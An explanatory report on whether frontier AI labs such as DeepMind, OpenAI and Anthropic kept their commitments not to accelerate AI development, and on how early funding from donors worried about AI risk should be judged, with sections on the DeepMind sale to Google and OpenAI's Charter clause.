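# AI labs' promises not to speed up AI, and how early funding from safety-minded donors has been judged

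## What the labs promised and how a promise or a donation can be judged

A frontier AI lab is a company that builds AI systems at or near the highest capability of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. People who feared the technology helped start all three. Some worried that criminals or states would use it for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and others that humans would lose control of the systems. Founders with these fears promised, in print or reportedly in private, to hold back, to pause or to stop competing. Some of the labs' first funding came from donors and investors who had the same fears.

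Many of these backers had ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement for using evidence to do the most good. The largest grantmaker associated with EA was Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. Most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

The companies outgrew such backers long ago. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story, Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November 2026, the largest on record. Eleven days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a system behave in line with human values and intent).

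### Why the speed of the frontier matters

Two texts in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, define the frontier differently. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is a set of voluntary pledges that sixteen companies made in May 2024. It defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced models, so the threshold rises whenever somebody builds a better one. California's SB 53 (2025) instead sets a fixed threshold, defining a frontier model as one whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 computing operations. A model above that threshold legally remains a frontier model after better systems have overtaken it, though the statute requires a state department to review the definition every year.

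Promises about racing should be judged against the moving frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems at the time. A lab pushes the frontier when it builds or releases a system more capable than any before it. Acceleration is broader and means making a given level of capability arrive sooner than it otherwise would have. A lab in second place can accelerate the field by publishing a method that others copy, or by alarming the leader into spending more. Pushing the frontier can accelerate the field very little if a rival was about to release an equally capable system.

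The main worry about speed is that it leaves fewer years for safety research and lawmaking. Both are slow, and a legislature does not work faster because a lab has raised more money. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless, and that it might prefer the transition to such systems to take centuries.

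However, a month of delay is worth more at some times than at others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down but held that the same proposal had made little sense in 2023. He thought the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control, while an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a lab that sped up AI in 2023 did less damage than its critics suppose. But his argument is only about alignment research, and work on law did not have to wait for stronger models. It also omits the possibility that early acceleration attracts rivals and capital, which make a later slowdown harder to arrange.

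Anthropic argued in 2023 that a lab worried about AI should still build frontier models because useful safety research needs them. In its view, the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models, such as debate. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides so that a judge can spot errors. Anthropic added that researchers need to see how safety properties change as models grow, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, the evidence will probably have to come from large models. OpenAI gave a more political reason in its Charter, the statement of principles it published in 2018. It said it had to be on the cutting edge to influence what AI does to society, because advocacy alone would not be enough.

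Amodei has since added the claim that a successful lab with good safety practices puts pressure on other labs to copy those practices, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He says those companies then took an interest in the practice almost without fail. This is one executive's recollection, which outsiders can't easily check. He also concedes the main objection in the same essay, writing that the method works better from the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field."

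The careful lab does more good than harm only if other companies would have built similar systems at a similar pace anyway. The lab must also stay careful once it has investors and customers to satisfy, and its rivals must copy its safeguards at least as readily as its products. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint has some force, since the track record in Amodei's essay is his own account as Anthropic's chief executive.

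Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it must make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from speeding the deployment of dangerous technology. A lab that credibly promised such restraint could offer its backers the benefits of frontier research while adding less to the race among labs, so people who would never have helped an ordinary AI company had a reason to help it.

### Four kinds of promise

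A commitment here means a statement about future conduct that others could reasonably rely on. The labs' commitments reached their audiences in four ways, and the quality of the evidence for each varies considerably.

Some promises are published texts in which a company states in its own name what it will do. The clearest early case is OpenAI's Charter, in which OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-minded project that came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. AGI is roughly a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI indisputably wrote the promise, but people can still dispute what it required, because OpenAI left the specifics to case-by-case agreements.

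Some promises are private assurances reported later. A founder tells an investor or a possible recruit how the company means to behave, and the listener repeats it, sometimes years afterwards, so even the wording is uncertain. In the LessWrong discussion under *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, one commenter recalled an Anthropic employee saying "something like" this: the company wanted to be near the front of the pack, so that its research stayed relevant, but not at the very front, so as not to speed up the race. If several listeners recall the same thing, it is more likely that the speaker said something like it. Their agreement is much weaker evidence of whether he was describing a current plan or committing the company to it.

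In a *conditional pledge*, a company says that it will pause, or will not release, if something happens. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and other companies signed one at Seoul. According to the UK government's announcement, they would in the most extreme circumstances "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below set thresholds. Conditional pledges are usually published too, but they deserve separate treatment because a lab can keep one for years without slowing down. How much a pledge restrains a lab depends on the condition and on who decides whether it has been met. At Seoul each company agreed to set out its own thresholds, with input from governments and other trusted parties "as appropriate".

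Sometimes nobody at a company states a promise, but people infer one from hints and conduct, and the company does not correct them. In its 2023 essay, Anthropic explained that it had trained the first version of its Claude model in the spring of 2022, had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, and had begun deployment once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. The essay describes only a past decision and does not state a policy of never releasing the best model available, but a reader could easily infer one. It is hard to say that a company broke a promise nobody made, but it may still deserve blame if it knew that people were giving money or changing careers because of that impression and kept quiet.

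Someone's understanding of what a lab promised can come from more than one of these sources. An investor might hear something in conversation, then read a public essay that seems to confirm it, and later be unable to say which persuaded him.

### What to ask of a promise

How much a statement commits a company depends partly on who made it. A policy that the board adopts binds the company in a way that a remark over dinner does not. A chief executive's remarks fall somewhere between. Listeners know he can set the company's course, so they have some excuse for treating his stated intentions as the company's. An ordinary employee can only report what he believes the plan to be.

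A promise matters more when the person who hears it gives something up because of it, such as money, a job elsewhere or a chance to object. The public can rely on a promise too. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites the Charter clause as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. A company that uses a clause this way is asking people to count on it. Legislators may also count on it, and put off a law because the industry seems to have bound itself.

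A promise needs to make clear in advance what would count as breaking it, or each side will later choose the definition that suits it. "We will not push the frontier" leaves unclear whether training a stronger model in secret would break the promise or only releasing it would, and how to judge a model that leads in programming but trails in mathematics. A promise not to accelerate progress is even harder to judge, because testing it requires knowing how fast the field would have moved without the lab. "We will not train past this threshold until these safeguards exist" is much easier to check, provided that someone outside the company can see the test results.

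**Did the company withdraw the promise openly before acting against it?** A lab has changed its mind if it announces a change and gives its reasons before acting. People who relied on the old promise may still feel cheated, since a donor cannot take back a grant, but they can adjust what they do next. If the lab acts first and edits the document afterwards, it has broken its word. Cases are harder to judge when a new document leaves out an old promise. Euronews (2026) reported that the principles OpenAI issued in April 2026 no longer included the promise to step aside for a safer project. Whether such an omission counts as open withdrawal depends on what the company told people about it and whether the condition that would trigger the promise had already been met.

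Some commitments allow their makers to revise them. On its page *Voluntary commitments*, Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its model development to safeguards, as designed to evolve, and notes an update in February 2026. The Seoul signatories also reserved the right to change their approaches and promised to explain any changes publicly. Such clauses formally permit almost any revision, so the remaining test is whether a reasonable person relying on the earlier version would have expected the revision that was made.

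California's SB 53 turns part of this into law by requiring large frontier developers (those with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year) to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. These rules make it legally risky to abandon a framework quietly, but they do not appear to stop a company from weakening one openly, and they do not cover assurances that a founder gave in private.

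### A rough estimate for money

Donations should be judged differently, by their counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the gift. This is because a donor can act on honest information, get every promise they want, and still speed up the AI development they fear.

A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. It is an illustration and does not describe any real grant. Suppose a donor gives a lab a sum G, the lab spends S a year, and other funders would have supplied a share d of the gift if the donor had stayed away. That share is displacement: one funder's money takes the place of another's, and to that extent the lab ends up with no more than it would have had. The lab then gains at most

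(1 − d) × G / S

years of spending. With a gift of $20 million, spending of $100 million a year and half the money replaceable, the result is 0.1 years, or about five weeks. If other funders would have covered nine tenths, it falls to about one week. If the lab spends $1 billion a year and half the gift is replaceable, it is less than four days.

A gift that covers five weeks of a lab's spending won't necessarily advance the frontier by five weeks, because money buys progress unevenly and the lab has rivals. Suppose the lab trails the leader by three months. Even if the gift brings its next model forward by five weeks, the leader still gets there first and the frontier doesn't move. If the lab is in the lead, the frontier can move by up to five weeks on that model. Over several generations of models, as different labs take the lead, the average shift in the frontier will be smaller than the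 lab's own gain.

The hardest number to estimate is d, because nobody can observe the investors who would otherwise have come forward. It is probably high for a famous company in a boom and low for an unknown one with no product. An investor displaced from one lab may also put the same sum into a competitor, in which case the displacement has not prevented any acceleration.

The calculation also works poorly for a lab's first funding. If a lab would not have opened without one backer, a result in weeks is of little use, because the backer's money created another competitor. Unlike a gift, an investment may return many times its cost, and the investor can spend the proceeds on safety research or anything else. Someone who buys existing shares from another shareholder gives the lab no new cash.

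The formula leaves out four further effects, any of which could outweigh the money. The first is influence. A funder may get a board seat, as Open Philanthropy did with its $30 million grant to OpenAI, and the seat's value depends on whether it changes any decisions. The second is talent, which may matter more. When a trusted funder backs a lab, able researchers who worry about AI may conclude that it is a good place to work, and their work can make its models safer, more capable or both. The third is reputation, because the same endorsement can reassure later investors and regulators who would otherwise have asked harder questions. The fourth is competition, which is the most likely to reach beyond the lab. A new, well-funded lab can prompt its rivals to hurry or, as Amodei hopes, to match its safeguards.

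None of these has a natural unit that can be added to the five weeks. A grant that gave a lab a few days' worth of spending could still have been a serious mistake or an excellent use of money.

The main cases, in order of date:

| Date | Lab | Promise | Early funders concerned about AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | DeepMind (founded 2010) | Private, reported later: an ethics board as a condition of the sale to Google | Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk |
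| 2018 | OpenAI (founded 2015) | Published: to stop competing with a safety-conscious project close to AGI, and assist it | Elon Musk; Open Philanthropy (2017) |
| 2022 | Anthropic (founded 2021) | Private, reported later: not to push the frontier, as some listeners understood it | Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz (2021); FTX (2022) |
| 2022 | Conjecture (founded 2022) | Published: limits on sharing research that could speed up capabilities | Sam Bankman-Fried, among other investors |
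| 2023 | Anthropic | Conditional: to pause training if safeguards fell behind capabilities | As above |
| 2024 | xAI (founded 2023) | Conditional: the Seoul pledge | Elon Musk, its founder |
| 2024 | Safe Superintelligence (founded 2024) | Published: no product before a safe superintelligence | None known |

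## DeepMind: investors who feared AI and the sale to Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in November 2010. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and computer game designer before he took up neuroscience, and he wanted to build AGI using the brain's methods of processing information. The company's mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else.

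The founders thought about safety early, but their plan depended on DeepMind being ahead. Sebastian Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026) describes Hassabis imagining elite scientists building a safe superintelligence in a secluded research centre. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about the biography, Hassabis hoped to manage the risks by getting the best AI developers onto a single team. If that worked, there would be no race. But a team that fell behind could hardly become the only one, so the plan gave DeepMind a safety reason to move fast.

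### The first investors

In 2010 few investors took AGI seriously, but some who did knew the people who worried about it. The Singularity Institute, an early AI-risk organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ran a conference called the Singularity Summit, which the investor Peter Thiel funded. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for the magazine 1843, writes that Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak there, mainly to get a minute with Thiel. According to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), which relays a New York Times report, he spoke to Thiel at a party at Thiel's house about the bishop and the knight, which have the same nominal value in chess but very different strengths. DeepMind later raised £2 million, £1.4 million of it from Thiel.

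Thiel did not invest to make AI safer. Hodson recounts that in a talk at the 2009 summit, Thiel said he worried less about a robot uprising than about the Singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, taking too long to arrive. He thought the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. Thiel was paying for a gathering of people who feared AI, but he wanted it sooner. By late 2012, according to *Book review*, he had decided against investing more because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream.

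Some accounts name Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped found Skype, alongside Thiel as one of DeepMind's original funders. Tallinn has corrected this, saying that his fund did not invest in the first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company. It is less clear why he invested. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, writes that investing in DeepMind first made Tallinn and Elon Musk fear superhuman AI. If so, neither man first invested to make the company safer. But Kahn covers both men in one sentence and may have simplified the order of events.

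Musk's investment in DeepMind seems to have mattered mostly because he talked about it. According to *Book review*, he bragged about it to Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, which may have helped prompt Google's interest. In early 2014 Musk tried to buy DeepMind himself, allegedly to safeguard it for humanity. When Hassabis chose Google instead, Musk turned against him.

### The terms of the sale

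Facebook also offered to buy DeepMind, for more money than Google. Hassabis turned it down, according to Mallaby, because Mark Zuckerberg could not see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Google could credibly promise enough computing power, which Musk perhaps could not. Reports of the price Google paid range from "more than $500 million" at the time to $650 million in later accounts.

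With several buyers interested, Hassabis and his co-founders could ask for unusual terms. On the day the news broke, Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, cited two people familiar with the deal who said Google had agreed to an ethics board to prevent abuse of the technology. Hodson later reported that, according to a source, the contract behind the board was called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It put any core AGI technology that DeepMind might create under the board's control, so that Google could not control it alone. Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. The other members' names were secret, and DeepMind declined to answer questions about the agreement.

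Another reported condition of the sale limited military use. Google has since agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for any lawful purpose. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* that Hassabis sold the company on condition that "something like this would not happen." Google and DeepMind have not published the condition's wording.

The review agreement was secret, so outsiders could not tell whether Google was keeping it. Only the parties could enforce it, and Tallinn, Thiel and Musk had no standing once Google owned all the shares. The reported terms governed who would control AGI and what Google could use it for, but not how fast it could be developed. The sale also gave DeepMind far more money and computing power to build AGI.

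### What became of the terms

The outside oversight barely functioned. Mowshowitz quotes a timeline by the researcher Andreas Kirsch in which the ethics board held one informal meeting in 2015 and was then "effectively abandoned". This meeting was apparently the one Mallaby describes at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans there and soon after backed OpenAI as a rival, which Hassabis saw as a double-cross.

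In 2019, Hodson's sources still described the Ethics Board as having solid legal force. Both accounts could be true, because a board whose powers concern AGI has little to do until somebody builds AGI, and it could legally exist for years without meeting. But such a board would have been useless for any decision Google made in the meantime.

DeepMind's leaders seem to have thought the contract was not enough, because they tried to leave Google. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, which draws on Mallaby's book, Hassabis and Suleyman got Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards making DeepMind independent again. Lawyers and bankers pressed Google for three years to let DeepMind go, but it did not. Google owned the company and had no need to sell. DeepMind also depended on Google's money, having lost £282 million in 2017 alone.

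Hassabis afterwards gave up on this kind of protection. According to Kirsch, he wanted to put the energy that had gone into "the trustless negotiation" into "creating real trust", and said that "Safety isn't about governance structures." His view has some merit, since the structures he had negotiated had not achieved much. However, if safety depends on trust in Google's leaders, outsiders have nothing to check, and Hassabis has little recourse if those leaders change their minds.

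The military terms tested that trust. In 2018 Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons and surveillance. The same year Hassabis, DeepMind and Jeff Dean, then Google's AI chief, signed a public pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Google dropped the exclusions from its principles in 2025, in a post that Hassabis co-authored, and made its agreement with the Department of War in 2026. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, resigned over the agreement. By his account, more than 250 DeepMind employees had signed his petition asking Dean to fight it. When Turner wrote to Hassabis, Hassabis referred him to two policy staff, who let his proposal lapse.

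Google withdrew its published principles openly, a year before it signed the contract, so people had a chance to object. The signatories of the 2018 pledge have a weaker defence. They can say that licensing a model for lawful use is different from building an autonomous weapon, but they also promised not to support the use of such weapons, and the contract does not rule out that use. If Mowshowitz describes the sale condition correctly, either Google broke it or Hassabis released Google from it. Hassabis maintains that "nothing's changed about our principles", which Turner finds impossible to reconcile with the 2025 post. Turner is an aggrieved witness to the internal discussions, but the pledge and the post are public, so readers can check them.

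### Did DeepMind promise to hold back?

No public evidence shows that DeepMind promised not to accelerate AI. Its founders told investors, recruits and Google that they intended to build AGI. The closest thing to a written commitment is the conditional Seoul pledge, which Google signed.

According to *Book review*, AI companies before ChatGPT seemed to have a policy of being fairly cautious about releasing new models. This norm was unwritten, but someone could have inferred from it that DeepMind would go on holding back. Mallaby thinks consumers' enthusiasm for ChatGPT destroyed the incentive to release models gradually. Five months after ChatGPT's launch, Hassabis told him, "This is wartime." Google DeepMind then competed hard, which probably accelerated the field but did not break a promise. Axios reports that the company's Gemini model pushed OpenAI into a "code red" at the end of 2025.

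Hassabis has nonetheless said repeatedly that the field is moving too fast for safety. At a Stanford event, he called the setting for AGI "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading labs (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). In July 2026 he published an essay asking for a new standards body within the US government. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, compares it to FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. The body would test frontier models before release, and its powers could grow to include "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary." Hassabis wrote that people could solve the technical risks only if they gave themselves "the time and space" to do it, which they were not currently doing.

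This is a proposal for what all the labs should do together, and it does not commit Google to slow down if the others refuse. Mowshowitz quotes critics who doubt that it would work. Aaron Scher did not believe that the body could verify or enforce a slowdown. Eli Tyre pointed out that labs would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and asked whether a company could escape review by keeping a model for internal use. This matters for a policy on speed because a lab could use an unreleased model to build its successor. Mowshowitz thought the proposal was good but insufficient.

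A few weeks later, in August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that Hassabis was handing over day-to-day control of the lab to become Alphabet's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's chair. He still has influence, but his statements are now weaker evidence of what the lab will do than when he ran it.

In October 2026 he told an interviewer that he expected AGI within two to three years. Earlier that year he had thought it was three to five years away. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said, according to Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. The same month, at a summit in Dublin, he described the year's hacks by AI agents as "early warning shots" and warned that larger ones could follow within a year or two, as The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026) reported. He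 called for better security and, according to Cybernews' *Google's AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin*, secure test environments and early access for defenders. Neither report mentions him calling for a halt, so his requests were modest for someone who thinks AGI may be two years away.

### How much the early money mattered

A shareholder with 1% can ask questions, give advice and make introductions, and founders may listen if they respect him. He normally cannot block a sale or fire anyone. No public account credits Tallinn with the ethics board. *Book review* names Suleyman as the DeepMind leader keenest to press Google for one, and the founders had leverage because they had other buyers. If Tallinn influenced the founders, he did it by persuasion, which leaves little public record.

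Whether other investors would have supplied the money depends on the round, and the first was probably hard to replace. Thiel provided 70% of it when backing AGI was a contrarian bet, and without him DeepMind might have started later, smaller or not at all. The AI-risk community's largest contribution to DeepMind may therefore have been the conference where Hassabis could meet him. The conference cost the community little, and it helped to start a lab that drew Google deeper into AGI and that OpenAI's founders reacted against.

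By the later rounds, Thiel was complaining that DeepMind was too mainstream, which suggests that other investors were willing to pay more than he was. However, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Demis Hassabis Ignored Elon Musk and Sold DeepMind to Google* (2026) says that venture backers had gone back on funding commitments by January 2014. Hodson says that DeepMind had plenty of cash and did not need to sell. 24/7 Wall St. is an investment-news site and not a strong source, but *Book review* also describes growing funding constraints that led to the sale. Most likely, DeepMind could pay its staff for a while but could not see how to pay for the computers it wanted.

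If so, DeepMind could get corporate money more easily than venture money. If Tallinn's fund had not invested, another investor might have taken the 1%. If none had, DeepMind would have run short a little earlier and probably sold to Google or Facebook sooner, perhaps on worse terms. Either way, his money seems unlikely to have brought AGI forward by much. Google soon spent far more on DeepMind than the early investors had put in altogether. DeepMind's staff cost £200 million in 2017, so the £2 million first raise would have covered less than four days of that year's payroll.

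The investment did return cash. The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* puts the sale price at $650 million and Hassabis's proceeds at $136 million. At that price, a 1% holding was worth about $6.5 million. Tallinn co-founded two existential-risk organisations, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, and gave money to MIRI and others. Kahn does not say how much of this money came from DeepMind, and Tallinn could have afforded many of the gifts with the fortune he already had from Skype.

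## OpenAI: the Charter's promise to stop competing

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and a group of researchers announced OpenAI in December 2015, the same year that Musk and Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans at SpaceX. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) listed Hoffman and Thiel among the backers, so Thiel, who had supplied most of DeepMind's first money, was now backing its rival too.

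In its opening statement, OpenAI (2015) called itself a non-profit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) traced its origin to a conversation at a kitchen table about developing AGI for humanity rather than for private profit. The founders were mainly worried about who would control AGI, and they responded by starting another lab, which was more likely to speed up AGI than to delay it.

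They did attach a safety condition to their plan for spreading AI widely. The press release, which *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced on the day of the announcement, calls for AI to be distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The copy on OpenAI's website now lacks the word "safely".

### What the clause requires

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development would become a competitive race with no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the specifics case by case, but it gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a typical trigger.

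OpenAI did not define most of these terms. It did not say whose values the other project must share, or how careful the project must be to count as safety-conscious. "Stop competing" could mean that OpenAI stops training new models, or only that it stops trying to reach AGI first while it goes on selling products. "Assisting" could mean lending a few researchers or handing over all of its computing power. The Charter also names no outside judge, so OpenAI would assess its rival's safety and chances while having an interest in finding the rival careless or far behind. Even if OpenAI judged fairly, a case-by-case agreement would need the other project's consent.

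The example threshold works poorly when several labs are close together. Suppose OpenAI and two careful rivals each have a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. Both rivals meet the threshold, so OpenAI would have to help two companies that are competing with each other. If the rivals had adopted the same clause, all three would have to stop competing and help one another. OpenAI could reply that the clause also requires a rival to be close to building AGI "before we do", and that neither is. On that reading, the clause takes effect only when OpenAI knows that one careful project has a clear lead.

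OpenAI states directly after the clause that it must be on the cutting edge, so it never promised restraint in general. A lab that followed the whole Charter would develop AI as fast as it safely could until a trustworthy rival was close to building AGI first, and then help that rival. The better OpenAI did at staying on the cutting edge, the less likely the clause was to apply.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and the first investors

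OpenAI's best-known act of restraint had nothing to do with the clause. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. It then released progressively larger versions, ending with the full model in November. The clause didn't apply because nobody was near AGI, so there was no project to assist. The delay did OpenAI little harm, since it had no product to sell.

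In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) now calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced". He says the worry led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, the practice of releasing steadily stronger systems so that society can adapt to each one. GPT-2 did turn out to be harmless by later standards, but this does not show that it was wrong to wait while nobody knew whether it was safe.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, controlled by the non-profit's board. According to OpenAI, every investor and employee signed an agreement that the arm's obligation to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake." This was probably the best legal protection the Charter's promise ever had, because investors would have had little ground for complaint if OpenAI had stopped competing and given its work to a rival. The agreements left OpenAI free to keep its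 promise, but nothing in OpenAI's description of them suggests that a rival or a member of the public could have forced it to.

Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Fortune (2019) reported that the first for-profit backers could earn at most 100 times their investment, and that Microsoft would become OpenAI's preferred partner for selling technology that fell short of AGI. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, said that OpenAI was not obliged to license anything and would not do so if it went against the mission.

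A year later OpenAI followed with GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2. This time it sold access to the model instead of publishing it. GPT-3 was still far from AGI, so the clause did not apply. But it gave other labs a strong reason to think that larger models were worth the money. Several of the people who built it soon left to found Anthropic, which gave OpenAI at least one rival that could plausibly count as safety-conscious.

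### ChatGPT and the rivals' response

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It was a conversational version of a kind of model OpenAI already had, and Anthropic had trained its first Claude months earlier without releasing it. ChatGPT therefore did little to advance the frontier, but it greatly accelerated the field by showing investors and the public how many people wanted such a product.

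The rivals responded within months. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, and Microsoft put an OpenAI model into its Bing search engine the same week. Anthropic released Claude in March. In April Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab. Some of this would have happened anyway, since at least two other companies had chatbots they could have released. ChatGPT probably started the commercial race some months early, perhaps a year. But the race attracted money that has since paid for much larger models, so ChatGPT could bring AGI forward by more than that.

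The clause's conditions were still not met. No rival claimed to be about to build AGI, and OpenAI itself did not expect anyone to do so within two years. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called it "conceivable" that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. Yet a race without time for precautions, which the clause was meant to prevent, was now easier to imagine, in large part because of OpenAI's own product.

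In its February 2023 post on planning for AGI, OpenAI described the Charter clause as being about "assisting other organizations to advance safety instead of racing with them". Three months later, in its post on superintelligence, OpenAI suggested that governments might set up a project for many existing labs to join, or that the labs might agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year. Under either proposal, all the labs would give something up together, whereas the Charter had committed OpenAI alone to stop competing.

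OpenAI came closest to doing what the clause describes in November of that year, when the board dismissed Altman. Reuters reported that the directors had approached Dario Amodei about replacing him and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and that Amodei declined. Merging with a rival whose founders had left over safety would have looked a lot like the stopping and assisting that the clause promised. But the directors did not publicly invoke the clause, and Altman returned within a week.

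### From charity to company

By 2024 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*, by a scholar of non-profits. Late that year OpenAI raised another $6.6 billion, which would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more ordinary company, without caps on profit. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed to a new structure. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, which controls a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group and owns about a quarter of it. Microsoft holds 27%, and other investors and employees hold 47%, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*.

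Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* quotes a 2025 letter in which Altman explained dropping the profit cap by saying it had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort". The Charter's promise to stop competing and assist also assumes that a single project will pull ahead. If Altman no longer expected that, he had a reason to revise the promise too, but OpenAI left it in place.

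The restructuring seems to have weakened the clause's legal position. OpenAI LP's first duty had been to advance the aims of the Charter. The new corporation must "advance its stated mission", as OpenAI's *Our structure* puts it, and consider the interests of all its stakeholders. That mission is a single sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity, and OpenAI could cite it to justify competing as easily as stopping. Before the restructuring, OpenAI had said the new company's rules would require this mission to guide safety decisions.

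Critics have also objected to the wording of OpenAI's mission. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed the word "safely" when it restructured. The Charter still commits OpenAI to build "safe and beneficial AGI", so this change matters less than who sits on the board. The directors would presumably decide whether to invoke the clause. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics a year after the deal, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Those nine would have to weigh the Charter against the company's interests. One of the other two is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026.

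### What Musk's trial decided

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its first years and left its board in 2018. He sued in August 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity" by turning the research project he had paid for into a business. He wanted more than $100 billion in damages, payable to the non-profit, and the removal of both men.

Elon Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI on 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland. The nine jurors found unanimously that he had sued too late (Los Angeles Times, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*, 2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding (Michigan Public, 2026).

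The court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding promises. The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that they also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach, or consider OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business.

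Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, so the cut-off dates were August 2021 and August 2022. He said he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. OpenAI answered that he should have known much earlier, and the jury agreed. OpenAI had publicly created its for-profit arm in 2019 and explained why. This is some evidence that it withdrew the promise openly, though Musk could hardly have known in 2019 that the profit cap would be removed too.

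Musk is also an awkward defender of the non-profit. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* recounts that in early 2018 he proposed taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary, or folding OpenAI into his car company Tesla. He said after the verdict that he would appeal, but the appeal his company xAI was pursuing against OpenAI by July was in a separate case about trade secrets. The claims at trial concerned charitable money, so the verdict does not settle what the stop-and-assist clause means or whether anyone could enforce it.

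### Does the promise still stand?

OpenAI has not deleted the clause. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found the Charter unchanged since at least March 2019, and it was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. But the principles Altman published in April 2026 do not include the commitment. In the closest passage, Altman expects "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is a prediction, and OpenAI could collaborate in this way while still competing.

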